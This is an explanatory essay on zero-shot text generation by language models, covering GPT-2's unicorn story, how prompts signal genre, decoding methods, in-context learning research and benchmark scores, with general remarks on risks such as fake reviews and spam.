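# Zero-shot text generation by large language models and its implications for misuse

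## What zero-shot text generation is

Zero-shot text generation is the use of a language model to write a kind of text that nobody trained it to write, from a prompt that contains no finished examples. A well-known early case is a news story about talking unicorns, printed in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, February 2019), the paper that presented OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The researchers wrote a 36-word opening in which a scientist has found a herd of unicorns in an unexplored valley in the Andes, and the animals speak perfect English. GPT-2 wrote the rest, naming the species and several times quoting the expedition's leader, an evolutionary biologist from a university in La Paz. Near the end, he suggests that only DNA could settle where the creatures came from.

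The story has flaws. It gives the unicorns four horns, and it says a mystery "almost two centuries" old has been solved, one paragraph after saying the animals were new to science. The researchers also generated ten versions and picked this one to print. Still, the story is structured like a news report, with a named expert and quotations in the right places, even though GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word of web pages, not to write news reports.

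### Tokens and probabilities

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, either a word or part of a word. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford and colleagues built this vocabulary from single bytes (the small units in which computers store text) by merging sequences that often occur together, so a common word gets its own token while a rare surname takes several. Because the single bytes stay in the vocabulary, the model can handle any string, including misspellings and invented names.

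Probabilities for single tokens are enough to give a probability for a whole text. Call the text x and its tokens s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Then

p(x) = ∏ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n

The upright bar means "given", and the large ∏ means that one multiplies together a factor for every token. Take the sentence "The unicorns spoke English", and count each word as one token. With made-up numbers, the four factors might be:

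- p(The) = 0.05
- p(unicorns | The) = 0.0001
- p(spoke | The unicorns) = 0.02
- p(English | The unicorns spoke) = 0.3

Their product is 0.00000003, or three in a hundred million. Any particular sentence is improbable, so it is more informative to compare sentences. If the last word were "Tuesday", with a probability of 0.00001 at that point, the whole sentence would be 30,000 times less likely.

This formula is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any sequence and requires no assumptions about language. It breaks a question that looks hopeless (how likely is this entire article?) into many small ones of the same form, which engineers can train a program to answer.

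Next-token prediction can also be used to generate text. The program computes the probabilities for the next token, chooses a token at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats. The user supplies the first tokens in a prompt, the text the model is given to continue or answer, and the model generates the rest. GPT-2 generated the unicorn story this way, one token at a time, from the 36-word prompt about the valley. The procedure has no separate step for outlining or checking facts, and GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at once.

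### Where the probabilities come from

A neural network computes the probabilities. It is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The full GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI also trained three smaller versions, the smallest with 124 million by the company's later count.

This first, general round of training is called pretraining. It needs no human labelling because the correct answers come from the text itself. According to the *GPT-2* page on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, the input is a stretch of text and the correct output is the same stretch shifted by one token. A mask keeps the network from using the tokens it must predict. Wherever the network gave a low probability to the token that came next, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise that probability a little. It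 repeats this across 40 gigabytes of text.

The choice of that text was a large part of the project. Most earlier researchers had trained their language models on one sort of writing, such as news, Wikipedia or novels, and Radford and colleagues wanted variety. Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, had plenty, but much of it was unintelligible, and paying people to sort it would have cost too much. So they borrowed a judgement that users of the discussion site Reddit had already made. They collected the pages behind every outgoing link that had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's score for upvotes. That gave 45 million links. After extracting the text, removing duplicates and cleaning up, they had slightly over 8 million documents, which they named WebText. They left out Wikipedia, because many of the standard tests draw on it, along with any link from after December 2017. (Karma,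 by their own account, is a rough sign that people found a page interesting, educational or just funny. It is no check on whether the page is true.)

Radford and colleagues argue that training a model to predict the next word can also teach it to write text on demand, such as a news story. Writing a review under a given heading amounts to predicting the words that follow the heading, and because web pages contain reviews under headings, pretraining already scores such predictions. A model that predicted all text perfectly would therefore also perform perfectly every task that the text contains. No real model is close to perfect, and in their preliminary experiments, in a simplified setting, a model learned tasks this way much more slowly than through direct instruction. The argument shows that such learning is possible in principle, but how far a particular model gets has to be measured.

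A model that has had only this training, such as GPT-2, is a base model. A base model continues text and doesn't necessarily do what the user asks. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as on an exam paper, because the web contains both. A chat model is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and decline some requests. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, made chat models familiar to the public.

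### One review, written three ways

Suppose that somebody wants a four-star review of a kettle.

In zero-shot text generation, the user sets up the task in words, without including examples in the prompt or changing the model's parameters. To get a review of a kettle from a base model, the user might write the kettle's name, a rating and the heading "Review", and the model continues the text. With a chat model, a sentence asking for the review is enough.

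In few-shot use, the prompt first shows several finished reviews, each beneath a product name and a rating, and ends with the kettle's name and four stars. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested this method at length on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2. The tests typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take in. The parameters do not change here either, so the examples have no effect on a new prompt that leaves them out.

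Fine-tuning does change the parameters. A developer collects reviews, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples according to Brown and colleagues, and continues training the model on those alone. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, and users could then request a particular star rating and product category. OpenAI also released samples from the fine-tuned model so that other researchers could try to detect them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) cites work by outside researchers, Adelani and colleagues, who needed to fine-tune only the smallest version of GPT-2 to generate Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing.

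Fine-tuning has usually given the best results on any one task, but each new task needs a new dataset, and the resulting model may do badly on text unlike its training examples. Zero-shot use needs only a prompt, but it is the hardest setting because a bare instruction often leaves unclear what the user wants. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which would leave a human unsure what to put in the columns. Similarly, the request for a kettle review doesn't specify the length or whether the reviewer is a customer or a consumer magazine, which a few examples would make clear.

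The term "zero-shot" had a broader meaning in 2019 than it did later. Radford and colleagues applied it to any use of GPT-2 that left the model unmodified, including a translation test whose prompt contained example pairs of English and French sentences. That test was few-shot under the definitions of Brown and colleagues. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces those definitions. The unicorn story is zero-shot in both senses.

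### Zero-shot does not mean unseen

GPT-2 was trained on many news stories before it wrote any. OpenAI did not publish the training data, called WebText, but other researchers built an open replica by the same method. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of offensive output from language models, compares the two collections. Nearly all of the most common sources in the replica are news sites. At least 2.3 million documents appear in both collections, and at least 272,000 of these came from news sites rated low or mixed for factual reliability. These are lower bounds because the matching method misses some documents and many sites have no rating.

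"Zero-shot" therefore means that the model had no training aimed at the task and no examples in the prompt. It may still have seen similar text during its general training. In the unicorn story, the form was very familiar and only the event was new (Radford and colleagues label the prompt "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training text). Brown and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a model learns a task on the spot or recognises one from its training, and they suspect that the answer varies. Translation must come from pretraining. Using a nonsense word correctly, just after the prompt has defined it, looks more like something learned afresh. I would not find it surprising if models recognised reviews, emails and news from training, since the web consists largely of such texts.

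This matters for misuse because the kinds of text that pretraining covers best are also the kinds that spam, fake reviews and propaganda imitate. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, OpenAI estimated that the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It could do poorly on highly technical or obscure subjects.

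The strict definition is hard to apply to chat models. Their further training includes many requests for writing, and outsiders can seldom find out whether any were for product reviews. People who call a chat model's output zero-shot usually mean only that the prompt contained no examples.

### Why one general model matters for misuse

Before such models existed, automating fake reviews meant writing templates or building a program, which would have been no help with fraudulent emails. A general model makes that work unnecessary. OpenAI feared that GPT-2 could be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). One model could serve all these uses, and the company at first withheld the full version for that reason. A year later, Brown and colleagues wrote that any "socially harmful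 activity that relies on generating text" could benefit, adding fraudulent academic essays and the abuse of legal processes as examples. A developer cannot deal with this by declining to build a separate harmful tool, because the same ability produces both genuine and false reviews.

In 2019 the convenience was still partly theoretical, because GPT-2 often needed several attempts to produce a good sample and that year's review generators relied on fine-tuning, which takes data and some skill. The chat models that the public uses in late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-2 and can write a fluent review or email from a one-sentence request. Their developers also train them to decline some requests, which GPT-2 was not trained to do.

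## How a prompt determines what kind of text follows

GPT-2 can follow the heading "Review" with a review, even though a base model has no setting for genre, because the next token depends heavily on the kind of document. After "The kettle", a customer review might continue with "leaks" and an instruction manual with "must". Pretraining rewards good predictions on every page, so it also rewards whatever helps the network distinguish reviews from manuals, even though nobody labelled the pages.

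The prompt serves as evidence of what kind of document it begins. The model's probabilities are roughly what someone would get by estimating which kinds of document could begin this way, then averaging over how each would continue.

### Which document is this?

The line "Scientists find herd of unicorns in the Andes" could be a headline, a tweet or the start of a short story. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 60% of documents with such an opening are news, 30% are tweets and 10% are fiction. The user then adds "LA PAZ, Bolivia", a newspaper dateline, which gives the place a report comes from. Suppose a dateline comes next in 20% of the news stories, 0.1% of the tweets and 1% of the fiction.

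Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities by multiplying each starting probability by the corresponding chance of a dateline, then dividing by the sum of these products, here 0.1213, so that the results add up to one.

| Kind of document | Before the dateline | Chance of a dateline | Product | After the dateline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 98.9% |
| Tweet | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.2% |
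| Fiction | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.8% |

The dateline makes news almost certain, even though only one news story in five has a dateline at that point. A dateline is 200 times as common in news as in tweets, so it raises the odds of news against tweet from 2 to 1 to 400 to 1. A hashtag could shift the odds toward a tweet just as quickly.

These odds then feed into the prediction:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | genre, text) × p(genre | text)

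The Σ means adding up the results for all the genres. If a hashtag comes next 40% of the time in tweets, 0.1% in news and never in fiction, its overall probability is about 12% after the opening line alone and 0.2% after the dateline.

Given only the opening line, the model writes in one genre rather than mixing all three. Each sampled token joins the text and becomes evidence for predicting the next one, so if a hashtag comes up, the rest will almost certainly be a tweet. Mathematically, sampling from this sum token by token produces the same distribution of texts as drawing a genre at random and then writing in it throughout. Ten attempts with only the opening line would produce about six news stories, three tweets and one piece of fiction. This may partly explain why GPT-2 often needed several tries.

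*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to define ambiguity. A prompt is less ambiguous the more one hidden task dominates the others. A simple measure of ambiguity is the total probability of every genre except the most likely one. In the example, the dateline reduces this probability from 40% to about 1%.

### Signs of genre inside the network

GPT-2 contains no table like the one above, only parameters, so we need experiments to find out whether it does anything like this calculation. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) provide one piece of evidence in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*. They ran passages through Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that anyone can download, and recorded the activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its prediction. Then they trained simple classifiers to identify the kind of text from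 the activations alone.

The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.98 when sorting passages written by a language model into five categories, such as narrative, instructions and code. (F1 combines the share of a category's items that a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct; 1 is perfect.) The best score was 0.71 on real web pages, which were sorted into eight categories that included news reports, opinion and personal blogs. The classifiers did worse on a copy of the network with random parameters, so some of the information about category must come from training. The web score is more informative because real genres overlap and machine-written samples are probably tidier than most of the internet. Neither score establishes that the network uses this information when it picks a word.

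There is also some evidence that a prompt's influence fades as more text follows it. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave small models two different prompts, followed both with the same human-written passage, and measured the gap between the resulting internal states. Beyond the first layers, the gap shrank roughly as t to the power −0.55 to −0.7, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt, so it became about ten to eighteen times smaller between 16 and 1,024 tokens. Xiang also proves a limit on the gap for very long texts, but it is too loose to predict anything at these lengths, so the evidence here comes from the measurements.

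If the result holds for larger models, the prompt sets the genre of a long generated article near the start, and after that the model keeps to the genre mostly because of the paragraphs it has already written.

### The formal version

The standard mathematical treatment concerns in-context learning, in which a model does a task using what is in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word, though the prompt doesn't say that the task is to name nationalities.

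In their account, each training document comes from a hidden "concept", which governs what tends to follow what. Short biographies, for instance, typically go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the first few sentences. Given a prompt, its prediction is then

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

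This is the genre sum again. The integral sign replaces the Σ because there may be a continuous range of concepts instead of three.

Prompts don't look like training documents. A real biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each example in the prompt supplies evidence for the right concept, but each join between examples adds some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that if the useful evidence outweighs the misleading evidence for every rival concept, the rivals' weights shrink exponentially as examples accumulate, and the prediction becomes as accurate as it can be. If each example halves a rival's weight relative to that of the right concept, ten examples cut it to about a thousandth. Longer examples also help, because they contain more ordinary text per join.

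To test the theory, they built an artificial language with five concepts and trained small networks on 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but not when they trained on a single concept, which left nothing to infer. In-context learning also did not appear when the training text contained every possible transition between tokens but in random patterns, so variety alone was not enough. It also failed on five new concepts absent from training.

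Two further results resemble the behaviour of real models. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings, a prompt with no examples did better than one with a few, as also happens with GPT-3 on certain tests. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unusual format of the examples is a distraction at first. This explanation fits zero-shot use fairly well, because a headline and dateline alone look like the top of a real article, while three question-and-answer pairs in a row may not resemble any particular kind of document.

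### How well does the theory fit?

This account fits closely in artificial settings. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, on synthetic numerical tasks whose ideal predictions can be calculated exactly. The gap between the network and an ideal predictor essentially vanished after three or four examples. The paper takes this as a sign that the network had identified the type of task.

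It is harder to judge whether large models trained on messy text learn from a prompt in a Bayesian way. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert guesses for statistical models, describes research from the same year which argued that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian. That research tested the "martingale" property: when the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian forecaster's present prediction must equal the average of the predictions it would make after one more observation drawn from its own forecast. (If I expect to be more confident tomorrow whatever happens, I should be more confident now.) The language models' predictions did not have this property.

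That is a serious objection to the strict theory, which makes a claim about exact probabilities. It is weaker against the looser claim that a dateline makes news text much more likely, since a model can update in the right direction by the wrong amount. Despite the dispute, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still uses a Bayesian account of large language models and treats their output as an average over hidden concepts.

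If a model followed Bayes' rule literally, it could never perform a task that was missing from its training data, because a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence arrives. Models trained on the artificial language of Xie and colleagues did fail at such tasks. But *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes other experiments in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor and still handled new classes of mathematical function.

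*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) suggests that a model could complete a long task that no training document contains, because the task may break down into steps that many documents contain. The unicorn story is perhaps a simple example, since few news reports cover talking animals but many introduce an expert and quote him. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives more weight to the limits of training data. It describes in-context learning as potentially very efficient on familiar families of tasks, but dependent on the assumptions built into the pretraining mixture.

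### Where the tasks come from

A "genre" can be as narrow as an English phrase followed by its French translation, or a long post followed by a summary. The web contains both, so a model trained on web pages can learn to translate and summarise without task-specific training.

Radford and colleagues found incidental examples of translation between English and French scattered through WebText, GPT-2's training data. In one, a speaker says in French that he is not a fool, and the English follows in square brackets. In another, a man who hates the word "perfume" says it sounds better as "parfum". OpenAI had tried to remove pages in other languages from WebText. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text, roughly 500 times less than earlier research on translation without paired texts had commonly used.

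GPT-2 could translate weakly between English and French when its prompt included example translations. It scored 5 from English to French and 11.5 from French to English on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best system that had also learned without paired texts scored 33.5 from French to English. GPT-2's higher score into English makes sense, because it had seen a vast amount of English and very little French.

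The summarising test isolates the effect of a cue. On Reddit and elsewhere, people put "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) before a summary of a long post. Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, let GPT-2 generate 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences as the summary. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. The average of three versions of the score was 21.40 with the cue and 15.03 without it.

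A few characters thus changed what GPT-2 did with the same article. They got it to write a summary, but it was not yet good at summarizing. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, almost the same as GPT-2's summaries, and the first three sentences scored 31.55. GPT-2's summaries tended to focus on the end of the article and to confuse details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

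### When the cue is too weak

Brown and colleagues ran into the tweet problem from the worked example when they tried to generate news with GPT-3. They supplied the opening line of a proposed article, and GPT-3 often continued it as a tweet, adding replies or follow-up tweets. News made up a smaller share of GPT-3's training data than of GPT-2's, which corresponds to lowering the 60% in the example. An opening line that might have been enough for GPT-2 was therefore not enough for GPT-3, which was harder to steer in this respect despite being larger.

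"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" addressed this by putting three existing news articles in GPT-3's prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of the article to be written. The GPT-3 articles that readers later struggled to tell from human journalism were therefore few-shot, not zero-shot.

Developers can also label the genre of the training text, so that the model doesn't have to guess it from the prompt. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) did this at Salesforce with CTRL, a model of 1.63 billion parameters, slightly larger than GPT-2. They put a label called a control code, such as "Wikipedia", "Books", "Reviews" or "Horror", in front of each stretch of training text. CTRL therefore computes p(text | code) instead of GPT-2's p(text), and a user who wants a review types the code for reviews.

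With the horror code, the opening words "A knife" led to a scene with a scream and a spider. The same words led to a review by a satisfied customer, whose husband cuts up his own meat, when the review code was used. Adding a rating to the code determined whether the review was positive or negative. Web addresses also worked as codes, even invented ones. A made-up CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister produced text about Bush and Blair when the address contained the year 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

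With CTRL's explicit labels, researchers can also observe the inference from text to genre, which stays hidden in GPT-2. Keskar and colleagues computed a sentence's probability under each code, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each code was given the sentence. They gave every code the same starting probability because they had found that the real proportions favoured the large sources too heavily. The method correctly identified Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, as the most likely source of Shakespeare's first sonnet.

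The method was sensitive to punctuation, however. For "Global warming is a lie." with a full stop, the top result was a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions, but without it, the top result was a forum where people ask for simple explanations. A full stop is evidence about where a sentence comes from, but few users would think of it as an instruction.

Labels make the output easier to control, but someone has to choose them before training. With a plain prompt, a user can request a kind of text that no one thought to label.

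### From probabilities to words

Once the model has its probabilities, the program then picks a token, and how it picks has a large effect on the text. Suppose the text so far is "The biologist was" and the model allows only five next words, with the invented probabilities in the second column below.

| Next word | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
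| surprised | 50% | 73.4% | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| delighted | 25% | 18.3% | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| cautious | 15% | 6.6% | 0 | 16.7% |
| Bolivian | 7% | 1.4% | 0 | 0 |
| purple | 3% | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |

**Temperature** sharpens or flattens the distribution. The program divides the network's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, and the squares are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.0049 and 0.0009. Dividing each by their sum, 0.3408, gives the third column. A temperature above 1 would instead make "purple" more likely.

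**Top-k sampling** keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2, only "surprised" and "delighted" remain, so the probability of "surprised" becomes 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or two thirds. OpenAI used top-k for the samples in its GPT-2 announcement.

**Nucleus sampling** keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Here the first three reach 0.9 exactly, so "cautious" stays in and the other two drop out. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method because a fixed k suits only some places in a text. A large k would let in nonsense after "The capital of Australia is", where one word should get nearly all the probability, while a small k would make the text dull after "She bought a", where hundreds of words would fit. Nucleus sampling keeps fewer tokens when the model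 is more certain and more when it is less certain.

Even if the model's probabilities are good, it helps to discard the tens of thousands of tokens at the bottom of the list, because each is very unlikely but the chance of drawing any one of them adds up. If there is a 1% chance per step of drawing a senseless token, the chance of at least one in a 200-token passage is about 87%, and the model then has to continue from the nonsense as if it were normal text.

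Holtzman and colleagues gave the unicorn prompt to the second-largest GPT-2 and sampled from the full list of possible next tokens. In the resulting text, the unicorns became cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros", who say "Lunch, marge." Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) that dropping every token whose probability falls below a suitable threshold can guarantee that each remaining token is possible in real text. The text can still be bad, but this guarantee explains why such a crude cutoff works.

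The choice of method also affects how easily software can detect the result.

### Why the likeliest words make bad text

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, often produces repetitive loops in open-ended writing. Holtzman and colleagues used the same GPT-2 model with different decoding methods to continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a passage as looping if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens occurring at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced loops in 73.66% of passages, compared with 0.36% for nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 and 0.28% for human text.

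Text can still loop when the model's output is chosen by looking further ahead. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at once and chooses the one with the highest total probability. With 16 candidates, 28.94% of passages looped. With 32 candidates on the unicorn prompt, the output attributed the discovery to the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and then repeated the university's name again and again.

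Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable, for nearly all the phrases they tried, including random ones. This is expected if the model uses the text so far as evidence about the kind of document it is continuing. Some web pages repeat themselves (menus, song lyrics, spam), and each repetition makes the passage look more like one of those. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, so it stays in the loop, while random sampling eventually draws a different word and breaks it.

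People do not write the most predictable text. Holtzman and colleagues compared methods by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Human writing scored 12.38, greedy text 1.50 and plain sampling 22.73, with nucleus sampling close to the human figure at 13.13. They suggest that avoiding the most predictable wording is a basic feature of language, since there is little point in telling readers what they could have guessed. If so, greedy decoding would not produce good writing even with a better model, because it would still choose the least informative word each time.

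Some tasks require the most likely word. When CTRL is asked for the capital of Australia, it gives Canberra the highest probability, but sampling will sometimes pick Melbourne or Sydney. Keskar and colleagues therefore chose the most likely token after lowering the scores of tokens that had already appeared, which kept the facts right and avoided most repetitive loops. These needs conflict in a fake news story, which should have varied sentences but still name the right capital.

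### Learning a task or recognising one

In the cases described so far, the prompt only selects among things the model could already do. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 sometimes learns a new task from its prompt instead, and later experiments have distinguished between the two possibilities.

Researchers can put wrong answers in a prompt's examples to test whether a model learns the task from them or recognises a task it already knows. Suppose that a prompt shows several film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative" at random. A model couldn't learn from these labels what makes a review positive, but it could recognise that the task is to judge the mood of a review, and do so if it already knows how. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that examples with corrupted labels can still improve performance, which favours recognition over learning.

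A prompt can also do more than help a model recognise a task. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested three families of models, including GPT-3, on a wide range of classification tasks. They separated recognising a task from learning a new pairing of inputs and labels. Recognition alone gave respectable results, but it did not improve with larger models or more examples. The ability to learn new pairings appeared as models grew, and it kept improving with more examples. The GPT-3 results fit this pattern, since adding examples tended to help the larger models more.

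The two abilities may interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both during pretraining and found that they compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. They also combined two small models adaptively, and the combination outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters.

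By 2026, few researchers had reason to defend either pure position, and the open question was how much a model can learn from a prompt. *CL-bench* (2026) tested this with 1,899 realistic tasks that require new knowledge supplied in the prompt. In February 2026, the best model it tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. Stronger models have come out since, so the figure mainly reflects how hard the tasks were for models at the start of the year. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) suggests a possible reason for the difficulty. The models it studied could learn the layout of an invented world from their prompts but largely failed to use it in a further task. Leading commercial models did better, especially when the layout was a simple line.

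For the common kinds of writing that cause concern about misuse, the model usually only needs to recognize what kind of text the prompt calls for. Learning from the prompt matters more when the text must follow unfamiliar facts, such as the habits of a particular office or the rules of a small online community, which the user has to supply.

### What instruction training changed

Given the prompt "Write a four-star review of this kettle.", a base model may well continue with "Write a two-star review of this toaster.", as if the prompt came from a list of school exercises. This continuation is plausible, but it doesn't give the user the review they asked for.

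Developers of chat models deal with this by training them further on many requests, each followed by a suitable reply. After this training, a reply is by far the most probable continuation of a request. In terms of the worked example, the training largely fixes the genre in advance as "helpful answer to a request", and the wording of the request determines what the answer should contain. In 2021, Xie and colleagues pointed to two studies in which further training on text in prompt format had improved zero-shot performance. Their theory suggested that it would, because such training makes prompts more similar to the text the model has been trained on.

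The user no longer needs to know that a dateline suggests news or that "TL;DR:" suggests a summary. But a request can still be vague or conflict with other parts of the prompt. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) studies how models combine a description of a task with examples of it, including when the description leaves much of the task unspecified or describes the wrong task. It uses synthetic tasks and warns that its results do not establish dependable instruction following in applications that matter. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* finds in a theoretical analysis that examples can make up for an instruction unlike anything in pretraining, but that when the instructions keep varying, the added confusion may grow faster than the evidence from the examples.

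The influence of instructions also fades, as it does with other prompts. Chat services usually place a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, before the user's first message. Xiang cites a 2024 finding that models follow these instructions less closely within a few rounds of conversation. When Xiang increased the network's attention to an instruction, the model followed it more often but also began to repeat its wording. Instruction training has made requests much stronger evidence of what text comes next, but no separate part of the program enforces them.

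After all this extra training, "zero-shot" is a loose label for a chat model's kettle review. Even the weaker sense, that the prompt contains no examples, is hard for outsiders to confirm, because a hidden system prompt may contain some. When a researcher compares GPT-2 with a 2026 chat model, the two models' "zero-shot" scores can reflect very different amounts of training on similar tasks.

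## How capability is measured without task training

Researchers have two main ways to test a language model on something it was never trained for. They can measure how well it predicts text from a new source, or write a task as a prompt and score the model's continuation. Radford and colleagues did both with GPT-2, and the two methods gave very different impressions of the model.

### Perplexity

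The usual measure of prediction is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) ), for i from 1 to n

Suppose a model predicts a three-token text one token at a time, and gives the actual tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average is 1.386, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, which is 4. This means the model did as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

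A single token with a very low predicted probability raises the perplexity sharply. If the third token had received a probability of 0.00125 instead of 0.125, the perplexity would be about 18.6.

Perplexity also depends on the unit being counted. If those three tokens make up two words, the perplexity is 8 per word rather than 4 per token, although the model's predictions are the same. (The whole text has a probability of 1/64; the cube root of 64 is 4 and the square root is 8.) Perplexities are therefore comparable only on the same text, divided in the same way. To compare GPT-2 with earlier models, Radford and colleagues divided the log probability of each whole dataset by the number of words or characters that earlier researchers had counted.

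### GPT-2's scores

GPT-2 beat the best published result on seven of eight language-modelling datasets, which are standard collections of text for testing prediction. It had not been trained on any of them, while some of the models it beat had been trained on the same kind of text as the test.

GPT-2's wins on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 were easier than they sound. Those datasets have only one or two million tokens of training text, so specialised models had little to learn from. GPT-2 lost on the One Billion Word Benchmark, with a perplexity of 42.16 against a record of 21.8. That dataset has the most training text, and its sentences are shuffled, so earlier sentences don't help predict the next one.

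GPT-2's largest improvement was on LAMBADA, a set of passages in which the task is to predict the last word of a sentence. People need at least 50 tokens of context to get it right. GPT-2's perplexity was 8.6, compared with 99.8 for the previous best result, from 2016. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the right word rose from 1% to about 12%.

GPT-2's top guess on LAMBADA was right 52.66% of the time. Most of its wrong guesses could sensibly continue the sentence but not end it, since nothing in the prompt indicated that only one word was missing. Radford and colleagues then ruled out very common words, which seldom end a sentence, and accuracy rose to 63.24%.

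OpenAI ran the same tests on all four sizes of GPT-2. The table uses OpenAI's original parameter counts, and the human scores come from OpenAI's announcement. In the Children's Book Test, the task is to choose which of ten words is missing from a passage.

| Model | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Penn Treebank perplexity | Children's Book Test, common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million parameters | 35.13 | 45.99% | 65.85 | 87.65% |
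| 345 million | 15.60 | 55.48% | 47.33 | 92.35% |
| 762 million | 10.87 | 60.12% | 40.31 | 93.45% |
| 1,542 million (GPT-2) | 8.63 | 63.24% | 35.76 | 93.30% |
| Previous best | 99.8 | 59.23% | 46.54 | 85.7% |
| People | about 1–2 | over 95% | unknown | 96% |

Every increase in model size improved the score, except the last one on the Children's Book Test, where the models were already close to human performance. Radford and colleagues found that all four models were still underfitting WebText, so longer training would have improved them.

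GPT-2 did much worse when it had to produce answers. In CoQA, a system reads a passage and answers a series of questions about it, some of which (such as "Why?") make sense only given the earlier ones. GPT-2 scored 55 F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, while people score about 89. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 of these questions, but it often used shortcuts, such as answering "who" questions with a name from the passage.

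GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU when translating English to French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it got 4.1% right, about five times as many as the smallest version of the model. Systems that could look things up scored 30 to 50%. The questions are hard to answer from memory, though: Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's developers, had thought of himself as good at trivia, but he got only 14 of 100 right under the same conditions, or 17 by a more generous count.

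GPT-2's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether its answer was correct. Among the 1% of questions where it gave its answer the highest probability, it was right 63.1% of the time. Its confident mistakes included naming California as the largest US state by area and Janet Yellen as the person who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve.

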